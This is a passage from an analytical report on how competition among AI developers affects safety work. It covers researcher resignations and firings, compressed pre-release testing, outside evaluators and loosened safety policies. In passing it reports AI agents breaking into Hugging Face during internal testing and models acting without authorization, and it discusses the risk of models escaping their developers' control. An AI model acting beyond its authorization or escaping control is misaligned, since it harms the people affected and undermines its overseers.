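These figures fit the idea that researchers prefer a cautious developer, but they fit other explanations about as well. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are only two percentage points apart, which is too small a gap to support a theory. The flows between companies are more striking, but SignalFire's researchers expected some of the imbalance, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. A company with four times as many engineers as its rival will lose four times as many to that rival as it gains, even if engineers at both are equally likely to switch.

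Salaries do not obviously explain Anthropic's lead. TechRepublic reported that Amodei was unwilling to match what Meta offered a small group of top researchers. But employees can have a purely financial reason to accept a lower salary at a young company if they expect its shares to multiply in value. SignalFire's data track where people work, so they cannot separate that motive from a concern about safety.

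The firm's next report, SignalFire (2026), gives no new retention figures for individual developers, but it confirms that competition for staff is intense. Recruiting and human resources make up 9.2% of employees across six AI developers, a higher share than at the large technology companies, and SignalFire attributes this partly to aggressive poaching.

If safety attracts researchers but rivals don't respond by spending more on it, the researchers have only changed employers. The most direct evidence that rivals do respond is Amodei's account of companies that became interested in Anthropic's practices after losing recruits to it. Amodei is well placed to know, but he also has an obvious interest in people believing this account.

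### The people who left OpenAI

A group of OpenAI's safety staff left the company and, having nowhere better to go, founded Anthropic. Later dissenters could go to Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, moved there in August 2024.

Anthropic's founders also added a competitor to the race, which usually increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some former employees think competition with OpenAI has strained Anthropic's mission of putting safety before speed. By leaving in protest, the founders may therefore have created a more careful developer while giving every developer more reason to hurry.

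Schulman's move was one of many that year. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and reportedly never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the same month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In October Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, resigned after more than six years, and OpenAI split up his team too. He wrote that no leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of restrictions on what he could publish. Lilian Weng, the company's safety lead, left in November.

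In the month Leike left, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, which can now stop a release. The timing suggests that the departures had some influence, but there is no other evidence of a connection. Meanwhile, the team responsible for catastrophic risks lost two leaders in under a year. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. By April 2025 the second, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had become an intern on a health-care team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated decisions about safety under an internal advisory group and that its practices remained "really rigorous".

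OpenAI remained one of the leading developers despite all this, perhaps because when a researcher who studies catastrophic risk resigns, the next product may arrive just as soon, or sooner. A company that cares only about profit fears losing the people who make its models better, so a threat to leave matters most to it when it comes from researchers who work on capabilities.

### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

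Jacob Coxon, one of those researchers, resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His case also exposes a weakness in the argument that competition for researchers raises safety spending. The developer with the best reputation may be under the least pressure to improve, because researchers who think it careless have few other developers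 to try, whereas those who think OpenAI careless can move to Anthropic.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

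Within a week, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, who could publish their findings without its editorial control. In his essay announcing this, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Such a commitment would normally take more than a few days to prepare, so Anthropic had probably started before Coxon resigned. The uproar may still have affected the timing.

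David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports the researchers' account. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had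 been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the three researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If the researchers are right, OpenAI decided it could do without three people it should be anxious to keep under the talent argument. If OpenAI is right, the case is little evidence of how much it values safety. Either way, the researchers fear that its handling of the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. Staff who are afraid to talk will find it harder to learn what their company is doing.

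*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements by late November that could slow its releases. It is hard to credit these requirements to Robinson or the three researchers, because the break-in and government attention had already given OpenAI strong reasons to act.

### Pressure from people who stay

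Employees can also press for safety without resigning. The staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023 shows how much power researchers have when they act together, but they have not used that power in the same way for safety. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement asking the US government for help, contained no threat to quit. Schulman, by then chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, signed it and added that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

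The statement may have had some effect anyway. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that some argued against training new ones. Researchers feared that executives would choose profit. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its delay in pretraining.

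That delay is the best recent sign that employees' worries and company policy can change together, but it does not show that one caused the other. Anthropic's leaders say they share those worries, and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Executives who were already worried might have ordered the same delay without any pressure from employees. The columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, suggests a more commercial motive, since a company cannot please investors with products too dangerous to sell.

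### Shares and sorting

Employees who are paid partly in shares have a financial reason to oppose delays. If a researcher holds $10 million of the company's shares and a six-month delay would lower their value by 5%, the delay would cost that researcher $500,000. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so many of his colleagues had far more to lose from a fall in the share price than from a cut in salary.

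Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep after leaving. Coxon left two months too early and said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held shares in OpenAI. But vested shares can also make people more independent, because somebody with several million dollars can afford to argue with an employer or quit. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested.

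Protest resignations can also leave a company with fewer safety-minded researchers. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers care strongly about safety and 100 of them quit. If only one in ten of their replacements cares as much, the number falls to 210. The company then risks fewer resignations when it next makes a decision these researchers oppose, and fewer people at its meetings will object.

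If the 100 go to a more careful developer, that company gains their work and a stronger reason to keep its standards high. But if they leave the most careless developer, an accident could become more likely, because in Polborn's model the player with the loosest restrictions sets the risk for everyone.

### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the dismissals, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thought chief executives faced real constraints from shareholders and rivals, and he did not expect governments to regulate in time. He also wrote that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years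 because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

Bengio conceded that people who stay have far more information and resources than anyone outside. He also offered an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which has no shareholders and had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. His offer gives researchers somewhere else to go, but it also means he was recruiting.

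The argument for researchers staying depends on what would happen if they left. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, and they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, including how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back. On that view, a developer becomes more dangerous when its careful staff leave, unless their absence slows it down a lot.

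Bengio's advice is more convincing for someone in Coxon's job than for someone in Leike's. A pretraining researcher who leaves may slow the developer down a little, with no loss of safety work. If a safety researcher leaves, the race continues at much the same speed with one fewer person looking for danger. Bengio would reply that safety work helps the company ship its next model, so withdrawing it might slow the race too. That depends on whether the company would delay the model or release it with less testing.

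A conditional threat to leave should raise safety spending more than resigning or staying quietly would. Once a researcher has left for good, the company can't keep them by improving. If 50 pretraining researchers said they would leave unless the company extended its testing by a month, it could compare the cost of the extra month with the cost of losing them. The researchers would need to trust one another to act together, because one who made the threat alone would be easy to replace.

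Benton left Anthropic to join METR, hoping to show that independent checks are possible and so change the companies' incentives. An evaluator with access like an employee's can see much of what staff see without owning the company's shares or depending on it for promotion. But evaluators also need staff who will talk to them, and Korbak says he lost his job because of the way he talked to METR.

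## Cases in which competition shortened testing or weakened safety rules

Most of what outsiders know about hurried safety testing comes from employees and outside testers who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously. The race models predict that competition lowers spending on safety, and these accounts are the main evidence on whether this has happened at real companies. Some are well documented, while others depend on a remark or two.

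### What counts as a case

A case requires evidence that a developer shortened, skipped or loosened a safety step, compared with what it had promised or used to do, and that competition was a reason. The second point needs separate evidence because a company without rivals can also rush a product when customers are waiting and every month of delay loses revenue. A tight launch date is therefore weak evidence of competitive pressure unless someone chose the date to beat a rival.

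Internal documents and sworn testimony are stronger evidence than an anonymous person's memory. An admission by the company is stronger still, since the company usually has good reason to deny the charge. Several witnesses are better than one if they saw different things, but a newspaper story still counts as one source when twenty other outlets repeat it.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some users soon got false or menacing answers, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing, according to HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing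 bot was a little weird* describes other warnings, which came in complaints on a support page from people who had tried the chatbot as early as December 2022.

According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, Microsoft said that it did not comment on rumors. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in Wired that Microsoft had done a lot of work on safeguards before the Bing launch, but that nobody could finish aligning a model in a laboratory, away from real users.

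There is decent evidence that competition played a part. The Journal's sources said the rush was partly due to Microsoft executives' misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's launch. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, a post by the blogger apicciano, quotes a New York Times investigation that drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. The investigation included an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things that the company could fix later. Schillace thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, and that the difference could be a matter of weeks. He sent the email in March, after Bing's chatbot had launched, so it shows how one executive thought about the race rather than why Microsoft chose to launch in February.

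The evidence that Microsoft skipped a step is weaker, because it shows only that the company rejected a partner's advice, not that it dropped a test it had promised to do.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, months before the model's public release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* summarizes a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which found that the trial had bypassed a joint board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review models before release. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony about the same trial from a former OpenAI employee named Campbell. She said the model was not a huge risk, but the company needed reliable safety processes before the technology became more powerful.

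Microsoft denied in 2024 that it had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. That denial and the claim that Microsoft skipped the board's review could both be true if Microsoft ran its own tests and considered them proper. Still, the evidence that it skipped the review is good. None of these accounts explains why it did so, and the episode can't be attributed to the rush that followed ChatGPT's release, because ChatGPT did not exist for most of 2022.

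### Google's Bard

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google then proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, and that Meta employees were circulating memos asking for faster approvals. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

For its investigation of Bard's launch, Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents. Its article, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), describes how Google loosened two steps in its product reviews. Google scored products on several measures of readiness. At a meeting in December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, said products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% on "fairness", Google's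 term for avoiding bias, might be enough for a launch. In March, members of her team reported in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled the evaluation, according to people familiar with the matter.

Google employees who tried Bard had found serious faults. One reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said its scuba diving advice could kill someone. An internal message asking Google not to launch Bard reached nearly 7,000 people.

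Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

This is the best documented of the early cases. Gennai disputes who overruled the reviewers, but not that Google launched Bard after they had objected. The evidence about competition is also strong, because Google had held back its chatbots before ChatGPT and changed its policy within weeks of its release. However, the protections Google loosened were mostly against bias and bad advice, and many of its ethics reviews had always been voluntary. The case shows that a rival can change how much risk a cautious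 company accepts. It is weaker evidence about tests for catastrophic dangers, which Google had hardly begun to run in 2023.

### GPT-4o

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. Its first big chance to apply them was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Three anonymous people said that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One complained that OpenAI had planned the post-launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

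OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that he had seen in April that time would be short. He and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars arranging for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. He thought one week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and said the team had agreed afterwards not to do it again.

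OpenAI's representative confirmed that the testing was compressed. The fallback plan makes the case less damning, because a bad result would not have forced the company to choose between safety and its launch date. But the plan could only help with dangers that the testers found within the week. The testers had also warned the internal advisory group reviewing their results that it would have little time to analyze them.

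The Post's article attributes the pressure to a launch date rather than a rival. In September 2024, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which they did by one day. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google, which left a week for tests that should have taken months. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Even without the complaint, the Journal's report and the dates make it likely that Google's plans influenced the timing.

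### From six months to a few days

The best-known report of reduced testing appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. Eight people, some OpenAI employees and others outside testers, said OpenAI had recently given them just days to evaluate new models. OpenAI had allowed about six months for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

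Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article, reports that testers of GPT-4 found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, so a one-week test using the same methods would have missed them. A person testing o3 said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and called the shift "a recipe for disaster".

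People complained about OpenAI's testing methods as well as the time it spent on testing. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune some models before testing them, which means training them further on a subject such as biology. This gives testers a better idea of what a determined criminal could get out of a model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested a checkpoint, a version of a model saved before training is complete, and then released a later version.

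Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models, and that no agreed standard required fine-tuning. A spokesperson told Obsolete that it was not "very fair" to say the company had reduced its testing. When o3 came out, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found the model below the "High" danger level in all three areas it tracked.

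The evidence that testing became shorter is good. It comes from eight people, some inside OpenAI and some outside it, and the company mostly defended the quality of its tests rather than giving different dates. Many outlets covered the story, but nearly all relied on the Financial Times, so their agreement adds no further evidence.

The evidence that competition caused the rush is reasonable but less direct. The sources attributed it to OpenAI's wish to keep its lead, though the accounts differ on which rivals it feared. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI, while *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), from Investing.com, emphasizes Chinese newcomers such as DeepSeek. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one tester gave a slightly different motive, saying that there was more demand for the technology, so "they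 want it out faster". Strong demand would give even a monopolist a reason to release sooner. An outside tester may also know how many days the company allows for testing but not why executives chose the date.

GPT-4 is an unusual baseline. It finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release increased competition, so OpenAI had less reason to hurry. That fits the critics' argument, since testing took longer when competition was weaker. But OpenAI was also testing a new kind of product for the first time, and any company might work faster after two years of practice. Microsoft was also running GPT-4 in Bing in India during those months of testing.

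### Automation and smaller steps

Automation probably explains part of the change. If people once spent three weeks asking a model thousands of questions about viruses and grading the answers, and software can now do it overnight, the company loses nothing by shortening that part of the test. But automation speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. Testers took two months to notice some of GPT-4's abilities, and they presumably spent that time trying things nobody had planned, which is much harder to automate. More time also lets testers repeat a surprising result to find out whether the model or the test was at fault.

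A second innocent explanation is that developers now release models more often, and each differs less from the last. METR relied on this in November 2025 when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let a model automate AI research or spread on its own without permission, so it mainly had to check that the new model was only a modest improvement. METR judged that it was, and called it low-risk for those threats.

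This is a sensible way to save time, but small improvements add up. If each of ten models is 10% more capable than the one before, the last is about two and a half times as capable as the starting point, so someone still has to do a full evaluation periodically. METR's conclusion also covered only the dangers it had studied. And OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so it may not contain everything METR wanted to publish.

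If smaller steps between models fully explained the shorter testing, testing time should rise again for big releases. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects dates from developers' and testers' own reports. The table combines some of these with GPT-4.5 dates from METR and GPT-5 dates from a copy of METR's report on that model.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
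|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Access to an earlier version one week before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
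| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days |

The figures measure slightly different things, since a tester with four weeks of access may not work for all four. Even so, they don't show a steady decline after early 2025. METR had four times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5, which is consistent with OpenAI allowing more time for bigger advances. Short tests were not limited to OpenAI, as Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, gave outsiders about a week. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) found that the longest continuous access one developer gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks.

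All of these periods are much shorter than the six months spent testing GPT-4. The comparison overstates the gap, because those six months included OpenAI's own testing as well as testing by outsiders. But a few weeks would not have been long enough to find what GPT-4's testers found after two months, unless testing methods had improved a great deal.

### Outside testers in 2026

In July 2026, some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were again getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they could use it. A tester who reaches the cap early in the week may lose much of a one-week test.

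The tests were becoming harder to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, received a request for a more difficult version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One developer dismissed this concern and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

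The evidence of shorter testing is fairly good, though Axios doesn't say how many testers complained or which developers they meant. The evidence that competition caused it is thin. Axios describes American companies racing to release models, but none of the testers it quotes attributes a particular short test to a particular rival. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, instead attributed short tests and limited access to the fact that developers let outsiders in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". A monopolist that disliked outside scrutiny could treat testers the same way.

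The length of testing before release may also be a poor measure of a developer's caution. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before any customer could use them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should start testing earlier because a model with bad aims could do harm during training or the developer's own tests. A developer that let them do so might give them only a few days just before release and still be more careful than it was in 2023. The testers' complaints suggest that such early access was not yet common.

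### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report with a new model, describing the tests and their results. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable models in the world, without a safety report. Google had not published one by mid-April, and Obsolete noted that Fortune considered this a breach of Google's promises to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Google said the release was experimental, it had already tested the model for safety, and it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a short report about three weeks after the release.

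OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no safety report. It said the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. That explanation is less convincing because OpenAI had released Deep Research, a web search tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that described it as a frontier model.

Both companies clearly departed from normal practice. But they published results late or not at all, which is different from skipping the tests. Late publication still does some harm, because outsiders can't object to a weak test before the model is in use. Obsolete attributed these lapses to competition, but no insider or document confirmed this. Writing a report takes staff time, so a company might put it off even without a rival.

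### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A developer's written rules avoid some of these problems of evidence, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The new version covers what happens if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards that it requires for its own models, on four conditions:

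- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must say publicly that it is making the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI presented the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. It does prevent the worst kind, in which companies repeatedly undercut one another. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 9 out of 10 and a careless rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 but not to 2. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all drop to 4, so one careless company could lead to weaker safeguards across the industry.

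Whether the second condition offers real protection depends on the type of danger. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same help adds little danger, because most of them would have used the first one. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each model is a separate source of risk. If three models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 27%, nearly triple the risk from a single model, even though each company could say that the others had already made the world dangerous.

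The clause meets both parts of the standard for a case in a limited sense, because it makes a rule looser than it would otherwise be and gives a rival's conduct as the reason. But it only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards. If OpenAI used the clause as written, it would have to announce that it had done so, and the announcement would be much better evidence of a case than most leaks are.

At the same time, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The first version of the framework had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models that act on their own. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused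 the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had abandoned its promise to test fine-tuned models. These changes loosened the rules, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI made them because of its rivals.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a widely noticed promise. If the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. The promise applied regardless of what anyone else did, with an exception for extreme emergencies.

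Anthropic weakened its safety policy in stages. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI's clause, it added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped the general promise to stop. Voss (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that the company had downgraded the policy under competitive pressure.

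The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves several of the strictest safeguards into the second category. In return, Anthropic added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it described as nonbinding targets on which it would publicly grade itself. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It kept a weaker form of the old promise, saying it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

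One reason Anthropic gave was that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could achieve the highest level of security without a government's help.

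This seems a stronger case than any of the hurried releases, because anyone can read both versions of the policy and Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. But competition was not the only reason, and the problem with the thresholds would exist even if Anthropic had no rivals. The timing also makes the role of competition harder to judge, because the Pentagon dispute came to a head that month and put the company under a different kind of commercial pressure.

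### A race to the bottom, or candor about one

Critics can read these revisions as a documented race to the bottom. Anthropic made an exception for cases where rivals were careless, OpenAI adopted a similar one, and Anthropic then gave up its main promise. Each company pointed to the others. A promise to stop was most valuable when stopping would be expensive, and the companies withdrew or qualified their promises as that situation came closer. A developer that sees its most cautious competitor abandon such a promise also has less reason to make one.

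Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft of Anthropic's new policy, worried in the same Time article that without a fixed threshold, the danger could increase gradually without ever causing alarm. A fixed threshold at least forces a decision at a definite moment.

The companies' defenders would say that the old promises were never credible. If Anthropic would have broken its promise under pressure anyway, an honest policy lets governments and customers plan for what the company will do. The old promise may also have distorted the company's judgment, because employees who know that failing a test will halt its most important project have a strong reason to interpret an ambiguous result as a pass. Regular risk reports without automatic penalties might be more truthful.

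This defense is persuasive about the wording of the policy, but accepting it means accepting the critics' larger point. Anthropic in effect told the public that it could not do alone what it thought every developer should do. That is the third premise of the critics' argument, and it came from a company that had tried to be an exception. The claim that one company's restraint does little is more doubtful, since even in Gan's pessimistic scenario the risk fell noticeably when one company nearly stopped.

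The companies' later actions are better evidence than either reading of the text. If the race-to-the-bottom reading is right, safeguards should have become weaker once the rules allowed it. Anthropic instead delayed its next model that November, which its new policy may not have required. One delay doesn't settle the question, but it shows that a company can loosen a promise without immediately using the added freedom.

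### What leaks leave out

The release cases come mostly from people who were unhappy enough to talk to a reporter. An employee who thinks the company tested a model properly has little reason to call one, and reporters have little reason to write about testing that went as planned. Suppose developers rush 10 of 40 releases, and the press reports on five of the rushed ones and one of the 30 careful ones. A reader who counted the stories would think that five in six releases had been rushed, when the true figure was one in four.

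There is also a bias in the other direction, because some hurried tests never become public. Some departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticize the company, according to former staff whom Platformer wrote about. Outside testers work under confidentiality agreements and need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Until recently, the law may have made the problem worse, since a developer that broke a purely voluntary promise usually had no duty to tell anyone.

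Companies publicize some of their cautious decisions, such as OpenAI's in September 2026 to scrap a release, which the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). But companies choose which decisions to announce, and unhappy employees choose which to leak, so the known cases show that competition has sometimes reduced safety work, most clearly at Google in 2023, but not how often. Measuring that would require a record of when testing began and ended for every release, including the uneventful ones, and who decided that it was enough. miclchen's list is a start, but it can include only the dates that a developer or tester chose to publish.

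## What developers spend on safety and when they have delayed by choice

The critics' claim is about how much developers spend on safety, and a list of rushed releases doesn't show that. Spending is hard to see from outside. Publicly traded US companies must report what they spend on research and development, but accounting rules don't require them to report safety research separately. Delays are easier to check, because outsiders know when a model came out and sometimes learn when it was ready.

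### Computing power and staff

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of one frontier developer's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to the developer's 2026 accounts. That share includes both safety research and the development of stronger models. Anthropic's S-1, which Gan quotes, describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it can shift between research, building models, paying customers and its own needs. Safety work could be part of any of these uses, since even answering a customer can involve running a filter on the request. The 5% share for safety research in Gan's models is assumed rather than measured.

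Figures on safety staff are also incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 were left. Anthropic moved more than 100 engineers to safety work in November 2026, but that work included security and monitoring, so the figures aren't comparable. If each of those engineers cost $1 million a year, the transfer would cost about $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so the transfer would cost about 0.15% of its annualized revenue.

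### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the most specific promise. In July 2023 it pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured to date on aligning superintelligence over the next four years, and it set up the Superalignment team. In May 2024, as the team fell apart, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to getting that much. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike wrote on leaving that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

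The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year and the supply then doubled annually. Setting aside 20 units a year would take 20% of the supply in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. If OpenAI meant 20 units in total over the four years, or 5 a year, the share in the fourth year would be about 0.6%.

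OpenAI could still say it has kept its word. The four years run until July 2027, and a fifth of its 2023 supply would be a modest amount by 2026, so other teams may since have used that much on alignment, though outsiders cannot check. But OpenAI chose the figure itself, and if Kahn's sources are right, within a year it preferred to use the chips for something else. That supports the weak version of the critics' claim. It is less clear that competition was to blame, since a company without rivals would also want chips for paying customers.

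### The one-third benchmark

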